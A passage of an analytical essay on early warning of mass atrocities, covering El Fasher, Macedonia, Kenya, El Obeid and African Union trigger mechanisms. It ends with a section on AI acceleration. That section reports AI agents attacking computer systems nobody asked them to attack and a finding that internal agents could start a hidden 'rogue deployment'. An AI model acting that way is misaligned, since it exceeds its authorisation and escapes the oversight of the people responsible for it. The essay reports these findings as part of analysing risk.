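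The city fell in October 2025. Raymond estimates that as many as 60,000 people may have died there between October and November, about ten times the UN's figure of more than 6,000 for the first three days. He bases this on reports from the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and satellite images showing more than 150 piles that look like clusters of bodies. The two figures cover different periods and the UN's is a minimum, but the gap is still very wide. In July 2026 allAfrica reported a UN minimum of 59,000 dead for the whole war, slightly below Raymond's figure for one city. Either the verified counts miss many deaths or his estimate is too high. There may never be a full count, because the RSF spent months burning and burying bodies.

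### What British officials considered

Britain leads the Security Council's work on Sudan, so its choices mattered more than its size suggests. In 2024 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office drew up an internal paper with options for protecting civilians. *UK aid to Sudan* (2025), a review by the independent aid watchdog ICAI, found that the government chose not to pursue a more ambitious approach because of "political obstacles and administrative resource constraints". Britain was more willing to pay for relief than to take on protection, and it doubled its annual humanitarian spending on the crisis to £231.3 million in 2024–25.

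Raymond gives a blunter explanation in *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026), the transcript of his appearance before the International Development Committee. He praises the FCDO's atrocity prevention team but blames "an absence of political will" among ministers. He says they did not want to damage relations with the United Arab Emirates, which he describes as the RSF's main military backer. In his view, protecting El Fasher required the government to say publicly that genocidal killing was imminent and to confront the Emirates over the supply of weapons. He says it did neither, even when he warned Lammy's staff in April 2025 of the coming attack on Zamzam, a large camp near the city.

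The Emirates deny backing the RSF, but Gavin (2026), in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*, points to ample evidence that they do. Gavin argues that every government able to pressure the Emirates fears losing something, such as investment or the use of military bases.

Raymond knows first-hand what he told British officials, but he can only infer why ministers did not act on it. He also has an interest in showing that the lab's warnings were good. ICAI's summary refers to political obstacles without naming the Emirates. Raymond's explanation is plausible, and Gavin reached a similar view about governments in general, but confirming it would require ministers' own papers.

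### Testing both explanations on El Fasher

The premise that leaders knew is better supported here than in Rwanda. The lab had a record of documenting RSF atrocities, regular contact with the right officials and specific evidence, and British diplomats had asked for its advice. Its mistake about timing in November 2023 may have damaged its credibility somewhat, but by April 2025 the city had been under siege for a year. If persuasion were the main problem, the lab should have had more influence than it did. It persuaded the atrocity prevention team, but that team had little power over policy towards the Emirates.

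The weakest premise is that effective action was available. Raymond's brigade needed a Security Council mandate and an agreement with Sudan's government. The UK government's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* notes that Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians that every other Council member supported. A mandate for troops was therefore very unlikely. British ministers could not have sent the brigade however willing they were, so by George and Holl's tests it was not a missed opportunity for Britain.

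Britain could have issued a public warning and pressed the Emirates without anyone's permission. These steps might have helped, but there is little evidence that they would have saved the city. American sanctions on companies in the Emirates in January 2025 did not stop the RSF, although pressure on the Emirati government would have threatened the RSF's supplies more seriously.

The FCDO's actions after the massacre are the best evidence that unwillingness played a part. In its 2026 follow-up, ICAI found that the department had taken up more of the options from its 2024 paper, increased its staff on Sudan and made a very senior official responsible for the country. Officials from across government were meeting every fortnight, and in February Britain launched an international coalition to prevent atrocities in Sudan. The staff shortage that had helped rule out a more ambitious approach in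 2024 therefore partly reflected priorities, which ministers could have changed before El Fasher fell.

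## Warnings that were followed by action: Macedonia, Kenya and El Obeid

Most of the warnings examined so far came before mass killings that nobody stopped. Outsiders did respond to the danger in Macedonia in 1992 and in Kenya in 2008. They also responded in June 2026, when the RSF massed troops around the Sudanese city of El Obeid, eight months after it captured El Fasher. None of the three suffered the catastrophe that people feared.

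Since most places at risk escape a catastrophe anyway, a case should meet three conditions to count as prevention:

1. Someone gave a warning before the violence began or grew.
2. The warning prompted a response.
3. There is good reason to think that, without the response, violence would have broken out or become worse.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a critic can accept that the danger was real and still think something other than the response removed it.

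### Macedonia, 1992–2001

Macedonia left Yugoslavia in 1991 without a war. The Yugoslav army withdrew early the next year and took almost all its heavy weapons, so the new state could barely defend itself. Part of its border with Serbia was in dispute. More than a fifth of its people were ethnic Albanians, many with relatives in the Serbian province of Kosovo. Diplomats expected the next Balkan war to break out in Kosovo and feared that it would spread into Macedonia and draw in Albania, Bulgaria, Greece and Turkey.

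In November 1992 Macedonia's president, Kiro Gligorov, asked the UN to send observers. Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali sent a small team to look at the borders, then recommended sending troops as well. The Security Council authorised the deployment on 11 December. Canadian soldiers arrived in January 1993, and a Nordic battalion of about 700 replaced them within weeks. The UN had never before sent peacekeepers to a country where no fighting had begun.

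The soldiers' mandate was limited to watching the borders with Serbia and Albania and reporting anything that might threaten Macedonia. They could not have stopped an invasion, but they would have seen Serbian troops cross the border, and a Serbian commander could not have been sure how the soldiers' governments would react. An invasion became riskier for Serbia in July 1993, when about 300 American troops joined the force. The United States later raised its contingent to about 500 and kept it there even after the battle in Mogadishu had turned Washington against peacekeeping in Africa.

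In 1995 the Council made the force a separate mission, the United Nations Preventive Deployment Force (UNPREDEP). It had about 1,100 soldiers at its largest and cost roughly $50 million a year. Its civilian head also mediated between Macedonian and Albanian politicians.

The mission ended when China vetoed its renewal on 25 February 1999, a decision that had little to do with the danger. Macedonia had recognised Taiwan in January. China argued that Macedonia was stable and that the UN had more urgent needs elsewhere. Less than a month after the veto, NATO began bombing Serbia over Kosovo, and hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed into Macedonia.

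Macedonia stayed at peace until early 2001, when ethnic Albanian guerrillas began fighting the security forces. Perhaps 200 people died before European and American mediators brokered a settlement that August. The settlement gave Albanians wider language rights and a larger role in the state.

This case easily meets the first two conditions, because Gligorov gave the warning himself and the Council acted on his request within a month. Supporters of the mission argue that it also meets the third, since Macedonia had no war while the peacekeepers were there and had one two years after they left. They can also point to the summer of 1994, when Yugoslav soldiers occupied a hill on the disputed border and UN officers negotiated their withdrawal.

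But Serbia had other reasons to leave Macedonia alone. Until 1995 it was heavily involved in the wars in Bosnia and Croatia. Serbs made up only about 2 per cent of Macedonia's population, compared with nearly a third of Bosnia's, so Serbia had no large Serb minority to arm there. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush also warned Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, that the United States would use force if Serbia started a war in Kosovo. Inside Macedonia, Albanian parties sat in the coalition governments, which gave their leaders a reason to prefer politics to fighting.

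The fighting of 2001 doesn't settle the question. The war in Kosovo had left the region full of weapons and experienced guerrillas, a problem that hardly existed in 1992. By 2001 NATO had thousands of troops in Kosovo and some in Macedonia, and they did not prevent the insurgency. A thousand UN soldiers might have spotted more of the arms smuggling, but they probably could not have stopped it.

UNPREDEP probably made it less likely that a border incident would escalate, but the stronger claim that it prevented a war is unproven. Deploying the mission was still sensible. It cost about a tenth of what Mueller's neutral scenario allows for a year of prevention in one country, so it didn't need to have a large effect to be worthwhile.

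### Kenya, 2007–08

Kenya held a presidential election on 27 December 2007. Three days later the electoral commission declared that President Mwai Kibaki had narrowly beaten Raila Odinga, and Kibaki was sworn in within the hour. The commission's chairman soon admitted that he did not know who had won.

Odinga's supporters in the Rift Valley attacked Kikuyu, members of Kibaki's ethnic group. On 1 January a mob burned a church near Eldoret where Kikuyu families were sheltering, killing about 30 people. Kikuyu gangs took revenge in the towns of Nakuru and Naivasha in late January. A Kenyan commission of inquiry later counted 1,133 deaths. More than a third were from gunshots, mostly fired by police. As many as 600,000 people fled their homes.

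There had been plenty of warning. Political violence had killed hundreds of people around the elections of 1992 and 1997, much of it in the same places. The commission of inquiry found that Kenya's intelligence service had foreseen trouble in 2007 and told the government, but that the police had not prepared properly. Kibaki had also filled most of the electoral commission's seats without consulting the opposition, breaking an informal agreement that had stood for ten years. Foreign governments could have pressed him over this months before the vote, but most regarded Kenya as the stable country in an unstable region.

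Once the killing began, outsiders moved quickly. Archbishop Desmond Tutu arrived within days, followed by a senior American diplomat and then by Ghana's president, John Kufuor, who chaired the African Union. Kufuor could not get the two rivals to meet, but both agreed to work with a panel of prominent Africans led by Kofi Annan, whose department had refused to allow Dallaire's raid in 1994.

Annan reached Nairobi on 22 January, and two days later Kibaki and Odinga shook hands in public. On 28 February they signed an agreement to share power, with Odinga as prime minister. That was 37 days after Annan arrived and 60 days after the disputed result.

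Several things made this speed possible. Nobody needed a Security Council vote or troops. The two leaders were fighting over offices they could divide, and each had influence over many of the people doing the killing. They were also under pressure. Western governments threatened to deny visas to politicians who blocked a deal, Kenyan businesses were losing money, and Uganda and Rwanda were running short of fuel because their supplies came through Kenya.

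Annan insisted that everyone else who wanted to help work through him. Otherwise, a politician who disliked one mediator's proposal could wait for a better offer from the next. When the negotiating teams got stuck in late February, Annan suspended their talks and dealt with Kibaki and Odinga directly, with help from Tanzania's president, Jakaya Kikwete.

The agreement came too late for most of the victims. About 1,000 people had died by early February, and the killing had slowed considerably before the signing. The handshake and the start of talks may have helped to calm people, but the gangs also had fewer targets because so many families had fled mixed areas. The deal's main achievement was probably to prevent a second wave of violence, which was a real danger because the attacks in Nakuru and Naivasha had been partly organised and militias on both sides expected more fighting.

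Kenya therefore meets the standard for stopping violence from growing, but not for preventing its outbreak. Annan's success also doesn't show that the earlier warnings worked, because he went there far more in response to the burning towns than to any intelligence report.

### The alarm over El Obeid

El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, lies on the main routes between Khartoum and Darfur. About 500,000 civilians lived there in mid-2026, including more than 100,000 who had fled from elsewhere. The RSF had besieged the city once before, from April 2023 until the army broke through in February 2025, according to GIWPS's *Eyes on North Kordofan* (2026).

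The RSF brought large reinforcements to the El Obeid area in June 2026 and attacked the city's fuel stations and markets with drones. Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese paramilitary forces mass near El Obeid ahead of expected assault* (2026) quotes military sources on 15 June who expected a ground attack within 72 hours. In a statement reproduced in Sudan War Monitor's *Fears of Looming Attack on El Obeid as RSF Build-Up Continues*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that in this war "clear warnings have failed to trigger concerted action". His envoy, Pekka Haavisto, telephoned RSF commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, who promised to protect civilians and let them leave.

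Global Issues' *Sudan* (2026) reports that on 20 June the members of the Security Council warned of an imminent risk of mass atrocities and demanded that the RSF halt its assault. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that can investigate abuses but cannot impose sanctions or send troops, held an urgent debate on 3 July. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) reports that rights groups had asked the council to meet before atrocities took place rather than afterwards, as it usually does.

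The Human Rights Council then adopted a resolution without a vote, although Sudan's government opposed it. UN Watch's *Human rights situation in and around El Obeid* (2026) quotes the text, in which the Council asked the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan to conduct an urgent inquiry "within its existing resources".

Some people, including Sohaib Hamed, a Sudanese journalist in El Obeid, thought the alarm was misplaced. At the start of July he said the roads were open, no build-up threatened the city, and drone attacks had been falling for weeks. In Radio Dabanga's *Sudan analyst* (2026), he argues that foreign governments were using misleading reports to push the army into a ceasefire that would help the RSF regroup. The conflict monitor ACLED contradicts him on the drones. *Can the RSF seize El Obeid?* (Eltayeb, 2026) counts 27 drone-strike events around the city in June, the highest monthly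 total of the war.

Eltayeb, an ACLED researcher, also made a more careful forecast than most. She thought an RSF attack very likely but a complete takeover unlikely, because the army still held a supply road to the east and was bringing in reinforcements. The RSF had failed to take El Obeid even when it had the city surrounded. According to Sudan War Monitor, however, it failed because it cared more about Khartoum and never made a serious attempt.

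### Diplomacy or the battlefield

The expected assault did not come in June or July. The table compares the diplomacy with the fighting. It draws on ACLED's *Where is Sudan's frontline moving next?* (2026), Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese army and allies recapture key North Kordofan towns* (2026), Bartlett's *Besieged Sudanese city faces relentless drone strikes and risk of mass atrocities* (2026), Radio Dabanga's *UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), and Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026).

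| 2026 | Diplomacy | Fighting |
|---|---|---|
| June | Guterres and the Security Council raise the alarm | The RSF masses troops; drone strikes reach a record |
| 1–23 July | The Human Rights Council holds its debate and orders an inquiry | Strikes on the city fall sharply; the RSF moves troops to Darfur |
| 25–27 July | | The army retakes the town of Bara and the highway to Khartoum; RSF drones hit El Obeid hours later |
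| August | More than 20 US senators call for action | Ground attacks resume to the south and east, cutting water supplies |
| September–October | UN officials report on the city; the fact-finding mission's mandate is renewed | Violence has spread to other regions |
| November | Britain lists its diplomatic efforts | The RSF gains a little ground in the south-east; the army advances slowly in the west |

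Awa Dabo, the UN's deputy human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September that drone attacks had declined in July because of international pressure, though she called the effect temporary. The timing fits her explanation, since the decline followed the statements of late June, but her office had helped apply the pressure and had an interest in believing that it worked.

Ali Mahmoud Ali, ACLED's Sudan researcher, gives a military explanation. The army had improved its air defences and jamming and had begun using its own drones to intercept the RSF's, which made El Obeid harder to attack. Meanwhile, the army's allies captured villages in North and West Darfur, and the RSF responded by sending in troops it had set aside for the attack on El Obeid.

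ACLED counted 18 drone strikes on the city in June. In the first three weeks of July it counted two strikes, plus three drones that the army shot down. Better interception can't directly explain most of the fall, because the RSF was sending far fewer drones. Its commanders might have held back because they were losing valuable aircraft or because they feared the reaction abroad.

The RSF's attacks elsewhere make it less likely that fear of foreign reaction explains its conduct at El Obeid. That summer its fighters attacked about ten Zaghawa villages near the border with Chad, burning several of them, and it attacked towns in the north with drones. Diplomatic pressure over El Obeid could have led the RSF to move its attacks to places that fewer people were watching. But the fighting in Darfur gave it a pressing military reason to move its troops, whereas the Security Council had attached no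 penalty to its demand.

The Security Council had called on both sides to stop fighting, but the army improved El Obeid's position by ignoring that call and launching an offensive in late July. Eltayeb (2026), in *Does the capture of Bara signal a turning point for the SAF?*, explains that the army gained a second and much better road link to Khartoum, while new trenches and barricades made the city easier to defend. AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026) reports that Dagalo responded by telling his fighters to consider themselves "unleashed", which suggests that foreign criticism had not restrained him.

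The fighting itself therefore explains most of the outcome. Diplomacy may have brought a few quieter weeks, but the RSF resumed ground attacks in August while El Obeid was still getting considerable international attention. In November a British minister told Parliament that Britain had initiated the debate in Geneva and that an inquiry had followed, but she did not claim that either had protected the city.

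El Obeid was not safe either. In early August, according to Bartlett, its residents were dealing with cholera, severe water shortages and as many as 40 drones overhead at a time. Reports from late November describe a grinding war with neither side making large gains, and no sign that El Obeid had changed hands. The surrounding communities had fared worse. Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese army consolidates control over North Kordofan Export route despite drone strikes* (2026) records that when the army entered Bara, it found that the whole population had fled. ACLED's Ali had already warned that the focus on El Obeid was obscuring a greater danger to the communities around it.

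El Obeid meets the first two conditions for counting as prevention. The warnings were early and the UN responded to them, which is an improvement on El Fasher. El Obeid falls short on the third condition because, although an attack was likely, there is little evidence that the response averted it.

### Consent, leverage, cost and mediation

| | Macedonia | Kenya | El Obeid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The government asked for help | Both rivals accepted Annan | Sudan opposed the UN resolution; the army rejected talks with the RSF |
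| Leverage | American soldiers on the border | Visas, aid and trade | Public criticism, with no penalty attached |
| Cost to outsiders | About $50 million a year and up to 1,100 troops | A small mediation team | Meetings, and an inquiry with no new money |
| Lead mediator | None needed at first | Annan | Haavisto, with no negotiations to lead |

Consent is the clearest difference between the cases. Gligorov wanted foreign troops, and Kibaki and Odinga both eventually decided they needed Annan, while Sudan's army and the RSF both still hoped to gain by fighting. Consent kept the cost down in Macedonia and Kenya and let outsiders act within weeks. But a government that welcomes outside help is also less likely to be planning a massacre, so consent may partly be a sign that a case was easier to begin with.

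Outsiders had possible leverage over the RSF through the United Arab Emirates. The American senators asked the administration to stop selling arms to the Emirates, which would have been a much stronger step than another statement. Washington would also have had more to lose than outsiders did in Kenya, where they risked almost nothing by threatening to refuse a politician a visa.

A single lead mediator helps only when the parties want a settlement or can be pushed into one. Annan tried again in Syria in 2012, as joint envoy of the UN and the Arab League. He had the same skills and reputation as in Nairobi, but President Bashar al-Assad thought he could win the war, and the Security Council disagreed over whether to pressure him. Annan resigned after about six months.

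Early troop deployments and respected mediators often fail to prevent wars, so Macedonia and Kenya alone make them look more reliable than they are. Rwanda also consented to a UN force before the genocide, and that force, UNAMIR, had more than twice as many soldiers as UNPREDEP in Macedonia. The difference was that powerful people in Rwanda were prepared to kill on a huge scale, and no government had put troops there whose deaths would bring a stronger army into the war. When Belgian soldiers were murdered, Belgium withdrew its contingent instead.

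Bosnia's government also asked for peacekeepers before its war began, and the UN did not send a preventive force. But Bosnia is a weak guide to what would have happened in Macedonia without UNPREDEP. Bosnia's Serbs already had weapons, political leaders and Belgrade's support, so a thousand observers might have achieved very little there.

The known successes may also not be typical, because quiet successes attract little notice. A fairer test would start from the warnings instead of the outcomes. Researchers could take every country that ranked near the top of a risk list in a given year, record what outsiders did in response, and only then look at where killing happened.

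## Tying warnings to responses agreed in advance

The UN responded within weeks to the danger at El Obeid in June 2026, but diplomats had to work out what to do while the RSF was massing troops. Many reformers want officials to agree more of the response before a crisis, including which signs will lead to which decision, who will take it and by when. Monnier and colleagues list unclear triggers among the causes of slow responses. They call for clear thresholds for action and for response protocols that agencies share.

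Such a plan depends on decision points, which are events, dates or thresholds, fixed beforehand, at which officials must choose among prepared responses. They are meant to stop leaders from continually putting off a hard choice because the evidence is still limited.

### Readiness, options and rehearsal

George and Holl propose that a government raise its readiness in steps as a warning grows stronger, much as armed forces move through levels of alert. When evidence is ambiguous, officials can then collect more information, consult allies and check their plans, instead of having to choose between ignoring the evidence and intervening. They can move up a level if the evidence gets stronger.

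The possible responses range from minor to major. If a massacre threatens, a government might begin with an extra political officer or a private message to a commander, go on to mediation, a public warning or sanctions, and consider troops only at the highest level. Officials are then more receptive to warnings, because accepting one no longer commits them to drastic action. But they can also use minor steps to avoid harder ones, since they can always ask for more information. Each level therefore needs a date by which officials must decide whether to move up, stay or move down.

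George and Holl also want officials to rehearse decisions before a crisis by working through who has to agree to a response, what it requires and what could go wrong. A rehearsal in early 1994 could have settled the disputes that later delayed American armoured vehicles for Rwanda. Rehearsal can also show that an option is unavailable. Officials who had rehearsed sending a brigade to El Fasher would soon have recognised Russia's veto as an obstacle and had more time to consider other ways of protecting the city.

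### How tightly to tie a warning to a response

Under the loosest arrangement, when a certain sign appears, named officials must meet to discuss it by a set date, though they may decide to do nothing. A stricter rule requires them to choose from a list of prepared options and record their reasons, even if they choose not to act. Under the strictest rule, the agreed response starts automatically unless someone stops it.

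The right response to agree on in advance depends on how often the warning is false and how much the response costs. Most warnings on a list like the Early Warning Project's are false alarms in any one year, so a rule can require a meeting about every listed country but not a deployment to each.

Automatic responses to warnings are best kept for steps that are cheap or easily reversed. Disaster agencies already use them. In July 2020 the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million for Bangladesh within hours of a flood forecast passing an agreed threshold. Automatic responses are easier to arrange for floods than for massacres, because responding to a flood forecast doesn't involve accusing anyone of planning the harm.

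The African Union (AU) responds almost automatically when soldiers seize power. It customarily suspends the country, and six of the AU's 55 member states were under suspension at its February 2026 summit, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026). A coup is easy to recognise, and the other members lose little by suspending the country. But the suspension comes after the coup, so at best it deters future coups.

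### Who collects, who receives and who may act

Africa's regional organisations have tried harder than most to connect warning with response. The African Union (AU) has the Continental Early Warning System, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) runs ECOWARN, and the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), which covers the Horn of Africa and its neighbours, runs CEWARN.

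| System | Who collects | Who receives | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU | Analysts at the AU Commission, with regional bodies and the AU's police, intelligence and counter-terrorism agencies | The Commission's chairperson and the Peace and Security Council | The chairperson can refer a threat to the Council; the Council can send missions or impose sanctions |
| ECOWARN | Monitors from governments and civil society | The ECOWAS Commission in Abuja and national response centres | National centres for local disputes; the Commission's president for mediation; member governments for sanctions or troops |
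| CEWARN | Field monitors and research partners in each country | National units run by governments, and CEWARN's office in Addis Ababa | Mainly the government of the country concerned |

### The African Union's missing trigger

The African Union's Peace and Security Council has formal powers that would have helped over Darfur in 2003, when Western governments kept the crisis off the UN Security Council's agenda. Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa, describes these powers in its *Review of African Unions Peace and Security Architecture in a New Era*, published in August 2026. No state can keep an item off the Peace and Security Council's agenda, and a state that is party to a conflict takes no part in decisions about it. The chairperson of the AU Commission can bring any threat to the Peace and Security Council without asking member states first, but Amani Africa considers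 this one of the Commission's most underused tools.

The system has no rule that turns a warning into a Council decision. Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation between the PSC and CPAPS on Early Warning* traces the first request for a "trigger mechanism and indicators" to a retreat in Cairo in October 2018. It also notes that a restructuring left the early-warning system without a dedicated unit, contrary to the treaty that created it. In February 2026 the AU's heads of state asked for a draft guideline with triggers, thresholds and timelines. Amani Africa's *Coordination between AUCTC-APRM-CISSA-AFRIPOL on Continental Early Warning Systems* (2026) reports that experts from the Council's member states discussed a proposed model that July.

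The same problem affects the African Peer Review Mechanism, through which 45 states let the AU assess how they are governed. Its chief executive says its reviews identified the tensions behind the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region nine years before it began in 2020, and the risk of electoral violence in Mozambique in 2019. These findings are too general to be warnings in the strict sense, but they could have prompted the Council to watch both countries more closely. In April 2026 the Mechanism and the Council agreed a declaration on closer cooperation. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Can early warning finally drive preventive action in Africa*, the declaration sets no threshold at which a finding must go to the Council and no time limit for a reply.

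A time limit may not help much if nothing happens when officials miss it. In June 2024, with El Fasher under siege, the Council told its sanctions subcommittee to identify the outside powers supporting Sudan's warring parties and propose within three months how to contain them. Amani Africa's *Monthly Digest on the AUPSC* (2025) records that the subcommittee had still not reported nearly a year after the deadline. In August 2025, two months before El Fasher fell, the Council asked for the work again without explaining why it was late.

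### Deadlines in West Africa and local warnings in the Horn

ECOWAS has gone further than the AU in backing a deadline with force. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost the election of December 2016 and refused to leave office. West African leaders said they would remove him if he stayed after his term ended. Their troops crossed the border on 19 January 2017, and he went into exile two days later.

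In July 2023 ECOWAS made a similar threat against the soldiers who had overthrown Niger's president. It gave them a week to restore him and said it might use force if they did not. The week passed and ECOWAS sent no troops. Niger and two other military governments left the organisation in January 2025.

ECOWAS set a clear deadline in both the Gambia and Niger, but only the Gambian deadline was backed by a response that its members were prepared to carry out. The Gambia is very small, Senegal had troops ready on its border, and the winner of the election wanted them to come. Niger is vast, its army backed the coup, and many Nigerians opposed a war next door. Neither crisis tested ECOWARN's monitors much, since the whole region could see what was happening.

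CEWARN began with a narrower task, watching for cattle raids and other clashes between herding communities near borders. It depends heavily on national units, so the government concerned largely decides the response. This can work for cattle raids, which governments usually want to stop, but it offers little protection when a government is organising the attacks, as Sudan's did in Darfur.

*High Expectations*, a 2024 study by the South African institute SAIIA, looks at what civil society groups contribute to all three systems. Governments and donors expect these groups to supply local knowledge and help with quick responses, but the study finds that the systems took a long time to become operational and that many of the groups lack capacity.

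### Wulf and Debiel on why the systems go unused

Wulf and Debiel (2009), in *Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanisms*, compared the three African systems with arrangements in South-East Asia and the Pacific. In a later article, *Systemic Disconnects* (2010), they give several reasons why regional organisations make so little use of early warning:

- Governments do not want to respond, or cannot. Wulf and Debiel think this is probably the most important structural problem, and say some governments make sure that regional bodies stay weak.
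- Analysts write general reports about possible violence, while decision-makers need information that fits the choices in front of them.
- Institutions are rigid, and address their warnings to a vague "international community" instead of to particular people.
- Organisations lack staff and money, or use them badly.

They also point out that an indicator may rise before wars without causing them, so officials can use a statistical trigger to decide when to meet but not to work out what would help. Models are also poor at predicting conflict in moderately stable countries and the effects of small incidents. A trigger tied to a risk list might therefore have missed Kenya in 2007, which most foreign governments regarded as stable.

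Later assessments reach similar conclusions. EUISS (2021) blames irregular contact between analysts and decision-makers, too few resources and the politics of responding. Human Rights Watch's *African Union* says divisions in the AU's Council continued to limit its ability to enforce accountability in 2025, especially because some members had active conflicts of their own.

Amani Africa concludes from this record that the AU's proposed triggers are unlikely to achieve much by themselves. It argues that most African crises develop in full public view, and that member states support prevention in principle but become cautious once it concerns a particular country. It would prefer that the AU make bolder use of the chairperson, mediators and existing reporting duties.

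Amani Africa is right that a procedure cannot create the will to act. But its remedy relies on a chairperson elected by member states, who has good reason not to accuse one of them. If a rule required the referral, the chairperson would no longer have to take the blame for it. The AU's record is therefore a stronger argument against elaborate guidelines than against a simple duty to meet.

### An example: a besieged city

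The table shows how a government on the UN Security Council might prepare for an attack on a foreign city like El Fasher. Any one sign is enough to reach a level, and the deadline runs from the day analysts report that sign.

| Level | Signs | Required meeting | Options | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | A force that has massacred civilians burns nearby villages or seizes a main road | Country officials, intelligence analysts and atrocity specialists | Buy more satellite images; warn commanders privately; fund local mediation | Minister for the region | 14 days |
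| 2. Siege | Food stops reaching the city, or the force shells camps and hospitals | Senior foreign, defence, trade and aid officials | Warn publicly; request a Security Council meeting; impose sanctions; press the force's foreign backers | Foreign minister | 5 days |
| 3. Assault | Troops mass for an attack, or the city's outer defences fall | Cabinet committee | Suspend arms sales to the backers; negotiate a way out for civilians; support any force with a mandate | Prime minister | 24 hours |

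Options from the lower levels remain available at the higher ones. The decision-maker may also choose to do nothing, but must give written reasons that a parliamentary committee can later read.

Under this plan, the RSF's burning of villages around El Fasher in the spring of 2024 would have triggered the first level, and the siege that followed would have triggered the second. Britain's foreign secretary would then have had to decide, more than a year before the city fell, whether to confront the United Arab Emirates. The foreign secretary might still have decided against it. The plan's main benefit would have been that a named minister had to make the decision, and had to revisit it by a shorter deadline if the danger grew.

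The Yale lab's mistaken alarm of November 2023 might have triggered the third level, which would have led only to a cabinet committee meeting and perhaps some telephone calls. But a prime minister who has spent an evening on a false alarm may be harder to convince the next time, so the top level should require stronger evidence than the others.

El Obeid shows why the levels need not come in order. In June 2026 the RSF massed troops while the army still held a road to the east, so a government would have gone straight to the third level even though the city was not under siege. It would also have needed a rule for standing down, such as 30 days without a new warning sign. Otherwise the city might have stayed at the top level through the quieter weeks of July, and ministers would have begun to ignore the warning.

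### Disputes and gaming

Officials who don't want to decide can argue over whether a threshold has been crossed, as UN officials did over the casualty count in Sri Lanka. Armed groups and governments can also adjust their conduct to stay just below the threshold. The AU's charter on democracy forbids changing a constitution in ways that undermine democratic changes of government, but the AU rarely treats leaders who extend their rule this way as it treats soldiers who seize power. The charter also bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore civilian rule, yet the AU lifted its suspensions of Gabon and Guinea after their coup leaders stood and won.

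Both problems are smaller when crossing the threshold triggers only a meeting. If analysts disagree about the evidence, officials can meet anyway and discuss the disagreement. Using several signs also helps, as does letting people who won't have to pay for the response judge whether a sign has appeared. Some gaming is even welcome, such as when a commander stops shelling hospitals to avoid sanctions.

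### Whether governments will bind themselves

Governments dislike rules that may one day apply to them or their allies. A draft decision for the AU's February 2026 summit included a request for guidelines on applying the membership criteria of the Peace and Security Council, which include respect for constitutional government. The Institute for Security Studies found that the request was missing from the final text. Governments would resist automatic sanctions or deployments much more strongly.

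But governments sometimes accept procedural limits. When African states agreed in 2002 that nobody could block an item on the Council's agenda, none of them knew whose crisis would come up first. A duty to meet is a modest extension of that rule. States can also agree to it more easily before a crisis than during one, when the country concerned and its allies know what they stand to lose.

### Old plans and missing resources

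Planners tend to prepare for the crisis they remember. The AU designed its standby force with the Rwandan genocide in mind. It assumed that member states would supply the troops and money for large operations and that the UN would reliably support them. According to Amani Africa, neither assumption held, and in April 2026 the Council called for smaller missions with a clear end date. Similarly, a list of warning signs based on Rwanda would include militia training and hate radio but not the drones that attacked El Obeid.

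Rehearsal protects against this better than a longer list does. Officials who have practised responding to several kinds of crisis will know whom to call and what each option requires, even if the next crisis looks unfamiliar. The plan should also let a senior official call a meeting over a danger that is not on the list.

The lack of resources is harder to overcome. The same AU summit that backed triggers took no action on a proposal to raise the target for its Peace Fund from $400 million to $1 billion. A trigger cannot supply troops or aircraft, just as the Security Council's vote for a larger force in Rwanda did not by itself produce one. Planners can reduce the problem by listing only options that already have money and staff, and by setting aside a flexible fund for the cheaper ones, as Monnier and colleagues suggest. If that leaves almost no options at the top level, ministers will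 at least learn this before a city is surrounded, while they still have time to fund better ones.

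## Warnings about AI acceleration: where the comparison holds and where it fails

In 2026 some of the people building artificial intelligence (AI) warned that it was improving too fast for anyone to keep it safe. Their main concern is AI acceleration, a marked speed-up in AI progress, especially from AI systems doing AI research. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, which helps produce better models that speed up the next round of work. In June Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, described where this could lead in *When AI builds itself*. It used the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

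The warning is that AI is already speeding up its own development, and that people will therefore have too little time to understand and control what they build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made both claims in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies joined his call to slow down.

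METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

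In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's research work by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of it from general instructions while people supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI shared each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude was therefore rating its own work. The share of work it leads also doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

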